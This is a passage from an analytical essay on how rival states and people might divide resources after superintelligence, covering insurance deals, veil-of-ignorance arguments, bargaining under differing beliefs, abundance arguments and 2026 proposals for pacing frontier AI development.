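Waiting also reduces the expected amount left to bargain over when one side already leads. Suppose the leader's chance is 80 percent, which leaves 8,409 units to bargain over, and news will move that chance to either 99 or 61 percent with equal probability. The amount would fall to 879 units at 99 percent and rise to 9,688 at 61 percent, which is closer to even odds. The average is about 5,284. Forethought proves that waiting lowers the expected amount in general in this example, not only with these numbers. Rational parties cannot expect the odds to move in a particular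 direction, because they would already have adjusted for it, and a move away from even odds reduces the amount by more than an equal move towards them increases it.

The leader may still want to wait. Suppose the parties always give each side its minimum and split the rest equally. At 80 percent odds, the leader would get 5,789 units and its rival 4,211. Waiting for the news is worth about 7,000 guaranteed units to the leader but only about 1,470 to the rival. The rival can therefore offer the leader 7,500 units now and keep 2,500, which leaves both better off than waiting. The weaker side gives up part of its share to get an early agreement, which is another way power affects the terms.

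This argument accounts only for information about who will win. If the parties wait, they may also learn what resources are good for, or which values they would hold after more thought.

### Deals about wealth and moral questions

Parties can also insure each other when they don't know how much there will be to share. In another of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. Annie has linear values, so this prospect is worth 55 guaranteed units to her. Bob has logarithmic utility, so it is worth 31.6 to him. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if they are rich, and that she will give him 8 if they are poor. This raises the value of the prospect to 66 units for her and 35.5 for him.

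Both gain by their own standards, but Bob's average holding falls from 55 units to 44. If many people made such deals, those with linear values would own much more of a very rich future. Forethought sees some merit in this because people with impartial moral aims often have roughly linear values. But a person who wants to own as many stars as possible also has linear values and would benefit just as much.

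A third kind of deal depends on the answer to a moral question. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a totalist view is correct, meaning that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. If it is, she believes each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good. Ben agrees about the chance but values resources equally in either case. Both start with 50 units. Ben promises Ava all his units if totalism proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4, while Ava's expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040.

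Ava can at most double her holdings by buying out one equally rich partner. In a large market she could multiply them by more, but only by about 10, because she would be betting everything on an event with a 10 percent chance. Believing the stakes were a million times higher would not raise this limit.

Somebody would have to decide whether totalism was correct. Forethought proposes using an advanced AI model that both parties trust. The model would answer a question whose wording they had agreed on, and it could declare the deal void. This would work for Ava and Ben if they accept its judgement. It would be harder for two states, because the choice of model and the wording of the question could largely determine the answer. The example also assumes that Ben is indifferent to risk. He ends up with nothing if totalism is correct, and few people would accept that risk for an expected gain of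 0.4 units.

### Deciding too early

The main objection to all these deals is that people would make enormous and lasting decisions before they were wise enough. Regret over a lost bet is no argument against betting, but people might also realise later that they had reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time, which is more serious. For example, someone might sell a claim to distant resources because they could think of no use for them, and later think of many.

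Forethought recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. People could likewise sell early claims on the output of superintelligence to a few insiders for very little, and they would find it hard to recover if they could no longer earn much from their own work.

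The essay suggests several safeguards. Parties might have to pass a test showing that they understood the deal. An agreed AI model could later void deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Society could limit how much anyone may promise, perhaps to 10 percent of their eventual claim.

A limit of this kind might sacrifice little of the benefit. Forethought proposes it for individuals, but it could also apply to the two states. If the winner gives the loser a tenth of its resources, it keeps 9,000 units and the loser has about 1,000. At even odds, this is worth about 3,000 guaranteed units to each state, compared with 100 for the race and 5,000 for an even split. A leader would accept it if its chance of winning were below about 98 percent, compared with 92 percent for an even split. With logarithmic utility, most of the benefit comes from avoiding near-total loss, so states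 that fear deciding too early could promise a small share and leave the rest open.

Another safeguard is to give the agreement an end date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. An end date keeps the parties from being bound indefinitely by terms they set in ignorance, but it also weakens the insurance, because if one state is far stronger when the agreement ends, the new terms will reflect its strength.

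Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a summary of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed more radical changes. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why the parties should fix the terms at all if they trusted later judges to cancel bad deals. They could instead agree on general principles of exchange and let wiser successors settle the details. This would avoid many mistakes, but the successors would know who had won, so the principles would have to be firm enough to stop them from favouring the winner. For example, the principles could require terms that both sides would have accepted at even odds.

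Michael Dickens preferred that the two states first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe. Cooperative states could settle the shares when they agree to wait. If they only agreed to wait, one might pull ahead in the meantime and have less reason to share.

### Real ignorance and the veil of ignorance

Philosophers have long tested whether rules are fair by imagining people who must choose them without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose behind this "veil of ignorance", and they reached different answers.

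Suppose the choice is between two societies of ten people. In one, nine people have a well-being of 100 and one has 10. In the other, everyone has 60. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being any of the ten and maximises expected well-being, so he picks the first society, where the average is 91. Rawls's parties choose the option with the best worst outcome (the maximin rule), so they pick the second.

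One reason for the difference is how Harsanyi and Rawls treat probability. Harsanyi thought that a person with no reason to expect one position more than another should treat them all as equally likely. Rawls ruled this out. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson, 2018) explains that Rawls thought the parties should not try to estimate the facts that the veil was meant to hide.

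The stakes were even more important to Rawls. He accepted that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, considered it rational when the cautious option guarantees something people can live with, they care relatively little about gaining more, and every other option could lead to something intolerable. The choice behind his veil is also permanent, so a person who gambled away freedom of conscience for a chance of more income could never win it back. Rawls concluded that the parties would protect basic liberties and fair opportunities first, and then allow economic inequalities only if they helped the worst-off group as much as possible.

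Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about what the veil should hide. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances, but not which person he will be. Rawls's parties don't even know what people in their society want, because an unjust society may have shaped those wants. For example, a chooser who gave equal weight to every existing desire would give weight to desires that come from racial prejudice.

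Gustafsson doubts that Rawls's parties would choose the rule for the worst-off, even if they had no idea who they would be. In his example, one option has two equally likely results. Either Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 1, or Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 5. The alternative gives each of them 2 for certain. Applying the rule to outcomes after the risk resolves (ex post) favours the alternative, because the worst-off person gets 2 instead of 1. But before the risk resolves (ex ante), Alice and Bob each expect 3 from the first option, so they can see that the rule works against them without knowing which of the two they are. Rawls himself favoured applying the rule to expectations, which would favour the first option here, but Gustafsson argues against that version too.

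States racing to build superintelligence don't know who will win, but they know their size, their wealth, their values and roughly their odds. Their veil of ignorance is therefore much thinner than the one Rawls proposed. He wanted to hide such facts because parties who know them can use what he called their "threat advantage" to get better terms. If the two states have equal populations and the same logarithmic utility, both Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's give each state 5,000 units, whatever its odds of winning. But if the states bargain knowing their odds, one with a 90 percent chance of winning could hold out for about 8,850.

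Countries with no chance of winning do even worse. Harsanyi's chooser would take their interests into account because the chooser might turn out to live in one of them. The two leading states don't need to insure against these countries winning, so they have no selfish reason to offer them anything. Forethought acknowledges that the veil is only partial and argues that deals come closer to maximising everyone's welfare as the ignorance becomes more symmetrical. That is a good reason for the leading states to agree early, but it doesn't give the rest of the world a good reason to accept whatever terms they choose.

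If two states really accepted the risk of losing, their promise would bind them in the ordinary way, which is an advantage over Rawls's imaginary contract. Critics of Rawls, including the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, objected that nobody is bound by a contract they never made. Rawls's defenders reply that the contract only helps people see what their own moral convictions imply.

### When the parties expect different things

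So far the parties have agreed on the odds. Suppose instead that each state believes it has a 95 percent chance of winning. Each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no fixed division could satisfy both. Honest discussion should reduce such disagreements, but it may not remove them if the parties start from different assumptions.

The best-known theorem about combining people's interests avoids this difficulty by assuming shared probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three conditions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Each person's ranking of gambles must follow expected utility theory, and so must the overall ranking. If everyone considers one gamble at least as good as another, the overall ranking must agree, and it must put the first gamble strictly higher if at least one person does. Harsanyi proved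 that the overall ranking then follows a weighted sum of utilities,

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

in which the weights stay fixed. The theorem doesn't determine how large each weight should be, so it leaves open the comparison between one party's gains and another's. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from gambles need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that well-being had no more exact meaning before decision theory supplied one, so this part of the dispute is largely about words.

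Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights no longer work when the parties' beliefs differ. He considered two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. They want its policy to be Pareto-optimal, with each party judging by its own beliefs. For some starting weights w₁ and w₂, such a policy must at each step maximise

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[u₂],

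where P₁ is the probability that the first party originally gave to what the machine has seen, and E₁[u₁] is the utility that party now expects. The party that predicted events better therefore gains weight over time. If the parties share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Suppose A and B jointly own an AI system that earns 100 units in each of two years, however fast the economy grows. It divides each year's income after that year's growth is known. A believes the economy has an 80 percent chance of growing fast in each year, and B believes the chance is 20 percent. Both think growth in one year is independent of growth in the other. Both have logarithmic utility and start with equal weights, so each one's share of the income equals its share of the total current weight.

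After one fast year, A's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so A receives 80 units. After a second fast year, the weights are 0.32 and 0.02, and A receives 94.1.

| Growth in the two years | First year's income, A and B | Second year's income, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 80 and 20 | 94.1 and 5.9 |
| Fast, slow | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 |
| Slow, fast | 20 and 80 | 50 and 50 |
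| Slow, slow | 20 and 80 | 5.9 and 94.1 |

At the start, each party considers the deal as good as a guaranteed 60.6 units in the first year and 68.8 in the second. An even split would guarantee only 50 in each year. Shifting the weights is in effect a bet on growth, and both parties prefer it because each expects to win. A policy without this bet would leave both worse off by their own beliefs, so Critch's theorem requires the shift.

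Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, hope that recognising these hidden bets could make joint ownership of powerful AI more attractive than a race. OscarD, one of the forum commenters, similarly proposed that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence and train it through a process of moral reflection that both accept. Each country presumably believes that sound reflection would support its own political system, so each would expect the result to suit it.

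### Could the loser still call the deal fair?

After two fast years, B receives 5.9 units instead of the 50 it would have received from an even split. A can point out that B knew the terms, preferred them, and would have kept all 94.1 units it would have received after two slow years.

B's best answer is that both parties agreed only because at least one was mistaken. If the true chance of fast growth was 50 percent, the deal was worth as much to each as 40 guaranteed units in the first year and 34.3 in the second, so both would have been better off with an even split. If A's belief was right, the deal was worth only 26.4 units to B in the first year and 13.0 in the second, and A believed this when it signed.

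Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with a duel. Two men each value winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is at least 85 percent sure he will win, so both prefer to fight. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, and the economists see no reason for society to approve of the duel on that basis. Two states that both prefer a race because each is 95 percent sure of winning are in much the same position.

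Their remedy is to respect unanimous preferences only where people agree on the probabilities. They proved that society should then average people's beliefs as well as their utilities. In the example, equal averaging would put the chance of fast growth at 50 percent, and A and B would split the income evenly in both years. But *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes people who agree on the probabilities only because each lacks information that another has. Honest parties who pooled their information would mostly avoid this problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who cannot settle on exact probabilities. It finds that a version of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting everyone's tastes, even when everyone considers the same set of probabilities possible.

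*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a simpler test. A deal passes if everyone prefers it under their own beliefs and there is also a single belief under which everyone would prefer it. An even split between the two racing states passes, because both would prefer it to the race if both believed the odds were even. The bet on growth fails because it adds risk without adding income, so no shared belief about growth could make both A and B prefer it to an even split.

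Under this test, a loser has good reason to accept a loss from insurance more readily than a loss from a bet. A state that wins the race and hands over 5,000 units has paid for protection that it needed at the time, whatever anyone believed about the exact odds. B lost because it was wrong about growth. It may not have been careless, since two fast years in a row would happen a quarter of the time if each had a 50 percent chance, and most of its citizens probably made no prediction.

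Rawls required his parties to consider whether they could willingly keep an agreement that turned out badly for them. Critch and Russell similarly warn that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after its hidden bets are settled. Under full cooperation, B will pay, but it may reasonably think the terms should never have allowed such a loss. Critch's rule also sets no lower limit. If the arrangement continued through five straight years of fast growth, B's income in the fifth year would be about 0.1 units.

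The parties could guarantee each other 30 units a year and let the weights shift only for the remaining 40. After two fast years, B would then receive 32.4 units instead of 5.9. Judging by its own beliefs at the start, each party would value the second year's income as highly as a certain 59.6 units, which is less than the 68.8 without the guarantee but more than the 50 from an even split. The parties would give up part of a gain that at least one of them was wrong to expect, and the loser would keep an income it could live on.

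## What stays scarce, and does abundance make the division unimportant?

A small guaranteed share may be all that most people need if AI makes the world rich enough. A country that receives 3 percent of a world economy a thousand times larger than today's gets thirty times what the whole world produces now, and may see little point in arguing about the rest. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has developed this argument in detail. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at a conference in London, he used "Paretotopia" for the range of outcomes in which all parties see very large gains.

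### When everyone gains enough

Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources. If resources grow by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If resources instead grow a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 200 times what it had.

How much the parties still care about their shares depends on their values. In the table, a party with satiable values fulfils a fraction r/(r + 1) of its wants when it has r times its starting wealth, so it starts with half of them fulfilled. A party with logarithmic values gains log₁₀(r), and the measure for a party with linear values is the amount of resources it has.

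| Share of the thousandfold economy | Multiple of starting wealth | Satiable values: wants fulfilled | Logarithmic values: gain | Linear values: resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 95.2% | 1.30 | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | 99.5% | 2.30 | 200 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.00 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 99.94% | 3.26 | 1,800 |

The abundance argument is very strong for parties with satiable values. Having nine tenths of the economy instead of one tenth would satisfy less than half a percentage point more of their wants, and they might lose more than that in a long negotiation. If nearly everyone were like this, the parties could pick a division by lottery and hardly anyone would have grounds for complaint.

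Drexler used logarithmic utility, which complicates the argument. Going from half of the resources to 90 percent adds 0.26 to a party's utility whether or not the economy has grown. But growth increases what the party could lose by demanding more. Suppose demanding 90 percent may start a fight that leaves the party with only its original holding. After growth of 50 percent, the party does better to make the demand than to accept half as long as the chance of a fight is below 59 percent. After thousandfold growth, the chance must be below 8 percent.

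This calculation is much weaker under full cooperation. If nobody will ever fight over the division, a party that asks for 90 percent risks only a refusal. If the request were granted, that party would still gain 0.26 and the other would lose 0.70.

In a footnote to a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler conceded that logarithmic utility describes people poorly across such large changes in wealth. Under logarithmic utility, going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would care much more about the first. He thinks this helps his case, because the parties choose while still at today's level of wealth. From there, 500 times and 900 times the present world economy may look much the same, though the difference may matter more to whoever later has to live with the smaller share.

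### A small share for everyone

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) looked for policies that people with very different politics could support. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence should shift each person's existing position, rather than arguing for one theory of justice. They also proposed three aims for allocating wealth and power.

One of these aims is universal benefit. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk of creating superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also get part of the benefit.

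Another is "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If a tiny fraction of the world's resources would fully satisfy some value, and people object mainly to using those resources, society should provide them. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine an economy in which 5 percent of output would give every person $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare. With a population of 7.6 billion, this requires a world output of about $6 quadrillion, or some 75 times the 2017 figure at market prices. Reaching that level would take a little over six doublings, or more than two centuries at the past century's pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years. But the economist Robin Hanson has argued that machines with human-level intelligence could double output every year or even every month.

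In such a world, how generous people are matters less than whether they are generous at all. A very rich state might end poverty everywhere with 0.1 percent of its output. Giving 1 or 10 percent instead would make little difference, but giving nothing would make an enormous one. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about a planner who cares a great deal about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. When the country is poor, the planner permits factory farming. Once it is rich enough, the planner acts against factory farming. Only a planner who doesn't care about animals at all would permit it at every level of wealth.

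This is probably the best practical conclusion of the abundance argument, because it requires little of anyone. But it only sets a minimum and leaves most of the division open. After a payment of 5 percent, somebody still owns the other 95 percent, about 70 times what the whole world produced in 2017. The condition about objections also excludes many things people fight over. Extra wealth can't satisfy both people who want abortion banned and people who want a right to it, because neither side's objection to the other's aim is about cost.

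The third aim, continuity, means keeping order and preventing unnecessarily large shifts in wealth and power. Bostrom and his co-authors distinguish concentration, where a few people come to own much more, from permutation, where people trade places in the ranking. Superintelligence could cause concentration by replacing labour, since wages are more evenly spread than income from capital. Most people have reason to fear concentration, but those at the bottom have less reason to oppose permutation. If everyone drew lots for each other's wealth, poor people would gain on average. Continuity therefore favours those already well off, and a poor country could accept universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity while rejecting part of this aim.

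### What growth can't supply

Relative position stays scarce however rich everyone becomes, because only one person in a hundred can be in the richest hundredth. Drexler imagined that AI could end poverty without changing who is richer than whom, so that billionaires build starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That would greatly help someone who now lacks clean water, but not someone who wants to be ahead of the neighbours. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill, gives the example of people who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have.

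Particular places are scarce in a similar way. There is only one Jerusalem and one seafront in Rio de Janeiro. If every bidder becomes a thousand times richer, the price of a house on that seafront can rise a thousandfold, and the same people will miss out. Even if technology produces convincing copies, a people that claims a holy city will still want the city itself.

The desire for political control is partly satiable. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of none. A society can give all its members a good deal of control over their own lives, but it can't give two groups the final decision on the same law, and anyone who wants power over other people needs those people to have less of it. Drexler describes the desire for power over others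 as a remaining problem, although he thinks good defensive technology could stop one party's wealth from threatening another's security.

Energy and matter run out eventually, and sooner if growth is fast. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. Energy use would reach the sun's whole output in about 44 years if it doubled every year, and in under four years if it doubled every month. Bostrom and his co-authors cite estimates of between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ reachable stars beyond the solar system. An equal division among 8 billion people would give each person at least 125 million stars, which is more than most people could name a use for but still a finite number.

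Other shortages would matter most in the years before superintelligence arrives. Companies need advanced chips to build and test AI, and new chip factories take years to build. Few people know how to judge whether a powerful system is safe, and they have to divide their time among different companies' models. AI could eventually do more of this work, but it would need some of the same chips.

### Why some people would never have enough

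For a party with linear values, abundance makes the division no less important. If its share of resources in the thousandfold economy falls from half to a tenth, it loses 80 percent of its utility, the same proportion as it would lose today.

Such values can be moral or selfish. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the examples of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who wants ever more copies of themselves.

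Linear values can also come to dominate in people who now care mostly about other things. As people get richer, they meet their most urgent wants first, then spend the extra money on whatever they tire of most slowly. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a hopeful version of this argument, that very rich people will give nearly everything to good causes because they have run out of things to buy for themselves. They think it has some force, but they see reason for doubt in how little billionaires give. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This is weak evidence that wealth alone doesn't make people generous, because some billionaires may be waiting to give later.

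### Goods that everyone values a little

Even selfish people with linear values may gain a great deal from cooperation if they share a moral aim. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to distant poverty. Nobody cares enough to pay for such a good alone, but everyone may prefer that they all pay.

The model has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person can buy basics such as food and shelter, simulations of themselves, or a shared good that everybody values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. A unit of any of these costs $1. A person's utility is

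uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where xᵢ is the person's spending on basics, yᵢ is their spending on simulations, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

The last dollar a person spends on basics adds 1/(2√xᵢ) to their utility. This falls to 0.025 when spending reaches $400. A dollar of simulations also adds 0.025, so the person prefers simulations from then on. A dollar given to the shared good adds only five trillionths to the giver's utility. But if all 10 billion people agree to give a dollar each, each person's utility rises by 0.05, twice what a dollar of simulations adds. Under such an agreement, everyone stops buying basics at $100 and gives the rest.

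| Ownership | Basics | Simulations | Shared good | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion for the owner, 0 for everyone else |
| Equal owners, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 each |
| Equal owners, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 each |

When ownership is equal, coordination nearly doubles everyone's utility, even though each person cares five billion times as much about their own simulations as about the shared good.

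The initial division decides whether that can happen. A dollar from every owner is worth giving only if the number of owners multiplied by 5 × 10⁻¹² is more than 0.025, which requires more than 5 billion owners. If 4 billion people own everything in equal shares, they spend nothing on the shared good, even if they cooperate perfectly. If there are 6 billion owners with the same values, they spend about $98 trillion on it.

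Unequal ownership has a similar effect. Suppose one person owns half of the $100 trillion and everyone else shares the rest equally. The others pool their money and spend $49 trillion on the shared good. The large owner benefits too, but would pay at most about $9,800 to make this happen, and spends almost all of their own $50 trillion on simulations. No further deal would help both sides, so this outcome lies on the Pareto frontier. Parties who divide resources before they cooperate may therefore rule out the future most of them wanted.

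Full cooperation wouldn't guarantee the $99 trillion either. People who keep every promise can still decline to make one, and each person does best if everybody else pays. Forethought modelled a contract among 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. Everyone who signs pays $1, but only if at least 900 sign. With 900 signers, each would get $9 worth of benefit for $1, yet in equilibrium the contract succeeds only about a third of the time, because people hope that 900 others will sign without them. A contract that needs every signature avoids this temptation, but it fails if one person refuses. People might even change their own values so they could honestly say they no longer cared about the shared good. For these reasons Forethought prefers taxes that citizens vote for, though some people would then pay for things they don't value.

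The result also depends on the form of the utility function. The table shows the percentage of all resources that goes to the shared good in Forethought's main case and in three other kinds of case it considers. The examples of those three kinds use invented numbers.

| Utility or habit | People | One owner | Equal owners, no coordination | Equal owners, with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g | 10 billion | 0% | 0% | 99% |
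| √x + 0.1√g | 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Always gives 10% | Any number | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| min(1, x) + 0.05g, with 100 units in total | 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, each extra unit of private spending is worth less to its owner than the last. A sole owner turns to the shared good after less private spending than a hundred owners would do in total, so dividing the wealth among them without coordination reduces the shared good to almost nothing. The third row is closest to how people behave now. Donors who learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they thought rarely give a larger share of their income, and if that habit persists, neither coordination nor equal ownership makes any difference. In the last row, each person wants exactly one unit for private use. A sole owner keeps one unit and gives away 99, while ten owners keep ten in total and give away 90. Concentrated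 ownership produces more of the shared good in this case, but it leaves the other nine people with nothing of their own.

A shared aim may also be bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And people may prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. If a billion citizens of one country value its glory a hundred times as much as a good that all 10 billion people share, each citizen does ten times better by pooling resources with fellow citizens than with the whole world.

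Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which a person treats their own choice as evidence of what many similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. If those agents share the moral aim, giving becomes attractive even if only one person holds power on Earth. This would make the initial division much less important, but the argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and on the existence of those agents.

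### Compromise between value systems

People with different aims can trade as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, and a minority want as much total well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Arguments like this helped persuade MacAskill to raise his estimate of how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of its potential to between 5 and 10 percent.

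The trade works because the majority's wants are satiable. Two groups with linear values have much less to offer each other. If each controls one galaxy, the best they can do is use both galaxies for something nearly perfect by each group's standards, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Even then, each group only doubles what it had. Often no such use exists. For example, two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have similar values, but neither would count worship of the other's god as a gain.

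The timing of the bargain can also change who gets what. If people bargained today under the Nash rule, many might be nearly satisfied with health, security and a good income, and they would leave distant galaxies to the few who want them. Once people are rich, more of those galaxies may be the only thing they still want, and satisfying them would take a lot of resources. Abundance would then make agreement harder, which is close to the opposite of Drexler's conclusion.

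Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. Honesty doesn't prevent such threats, and a reputation for keeping one's word makes them more believable. Parties who want to gain from compromise would need a separate agreement not to threaten each other.

### Dividing a limit on computing power

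The parties may have to divide something they have agreed to limit before anyone is rich enough for these trades. Suppose bloc X uses 70 units of AI computing power, Y uses 25 and Z uses 5, and they agree for safety's sake to cut the total from 100 units to at most 80. X has 10 percent of the population and 45 percent of economic output, Y has 30 and 35 percent, and Z has 60 and 20 percent.

The blocs could divide the 80 units by any of these measures. The table also shows what they would pay each other if they traded permits at $10 billion per unit a year and the computers ended up running in the same places under every rule, with 56 units in X, 20 in Y and 4 in Z.

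| Rule | X's permits | Y's permits | Z's permits | Yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present use | 56 | 20 | 4 | None |
| Output | 36 | 28 | 16 | X pays $200 billion; Y gets $80 billion and Z $120 billion |
| Population | 8 | 24 | 48 | X pays $480 billion; Y gets $40 billion and Z $440 billion |

Dividing permits by population instead of present use gives X one-seventh as many and Z twelve times as many. All three rules allow the same total and limit the danger equally well.

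X can argue that it built its data centres lawfully and that a cut of one fifth for everybody is even-handed. Z can reply that an accident in one of those data centres would kill Z's citizens too. Output is harder to defend on principle. It roughly measures who can afford computers and put them to use, and it may appeal mainly because it falls between the other two.

Even when permits can be traded, the choice of rule affects influence as well as money, because computing power brings influence. If Z sold 44 permits for $440 billion a year, X might then build a system that decides Z's future. Z could instead leave those permits unused, which would cut the world's total from 80 units to 36. A division by population would therefore give the most populous bloc a large say in how much risk the world takes.

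Safety researchers' time may need a different rule. An accident anywhere could harm everyone, so the blocs have reason to send researchers wherever they would reduce the danger most. This would often be X, which has the most advanced systems. Y and Z would then be helping the leader succeed and could fairly ask for something in return.

### Carbon and vaccines

Governments have faced a similar choice over carbon dioxide. The United Nations' climate panel estimated in 2021 that the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and produces about 13 percent of its carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, while India has about 18 percent of the people and produces about 8 percent. If governments divided these emissions by population, India would get more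 than four times the American share, but it would get less than two thirds of the American share if they went by present emissions.

They have never agreed on either. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set rich countries' targets as percentages of their past emissions, so countries that had polluted more could go on polluting more. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. When the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, governments gave companies most of their permits for free, based largely on past emissions. Many power companies still raised their prices as if they had paid for the permits.

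One compromise, "contraction and convergence", starts from present emissions and moves to equal shares per person by an agreed date. It would suit AI less well, because superintelligence could arrive before the shares converge, and Z's larger share would then come too late. If the three blocs moved steadily over ten years from shares based on present use to shares based on population, and superintelligence arrived at the end of the third year, X would still have about 42 of the 80 units and Z about 17.

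COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, had the same timing problem. It planned to supply countries in proportion to population until each had enough doses for 20 percent of its people, and then to give more weight to need. Meanwhile, rich countries bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half. By 2022 the world had plenty of vaccine, but people had already died waiting for it.

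Full cooperation could have prevented rich countries from buying doses separately, if they had promised not to, but it wouldn't have settled how to divide the doses. Equal shares gave a country in the middle of a deadly outbreak no more doses per person than a country with hardly any cases.

### Who may use the room under a limit?

Leading AI companies proposed limits of their own in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers build AI above a given level of capability, either in one country or worldwide. This definition covers timing but doesn't specify who may build such AI.

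Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He argued that developers could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This amounts to a division by present position, in which the current leaders keep their lead.

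In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. None of these is itself a rule for dividing development. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If every company had to wait equally long, their ranking would probably change little. Amodei also supports continued export controls on China, which would further limit one rival.

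Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. That lead gives rivals and other countries a reason to want a say in the terms. It doesn't show that the plan is wrong, since a slowdown could hurt the leader more than anyone else.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Neither the limits nor the safeguard requirement determines who gets the capability allowed below each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way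 of saying there are no limits".

If the limits did hold, they would delay rivals by different amounts. The leader would reach each limit first and have to stop while the others caught up. But it would also have the most time and money to demonstrate its safeguards, so it might be the first to move on.

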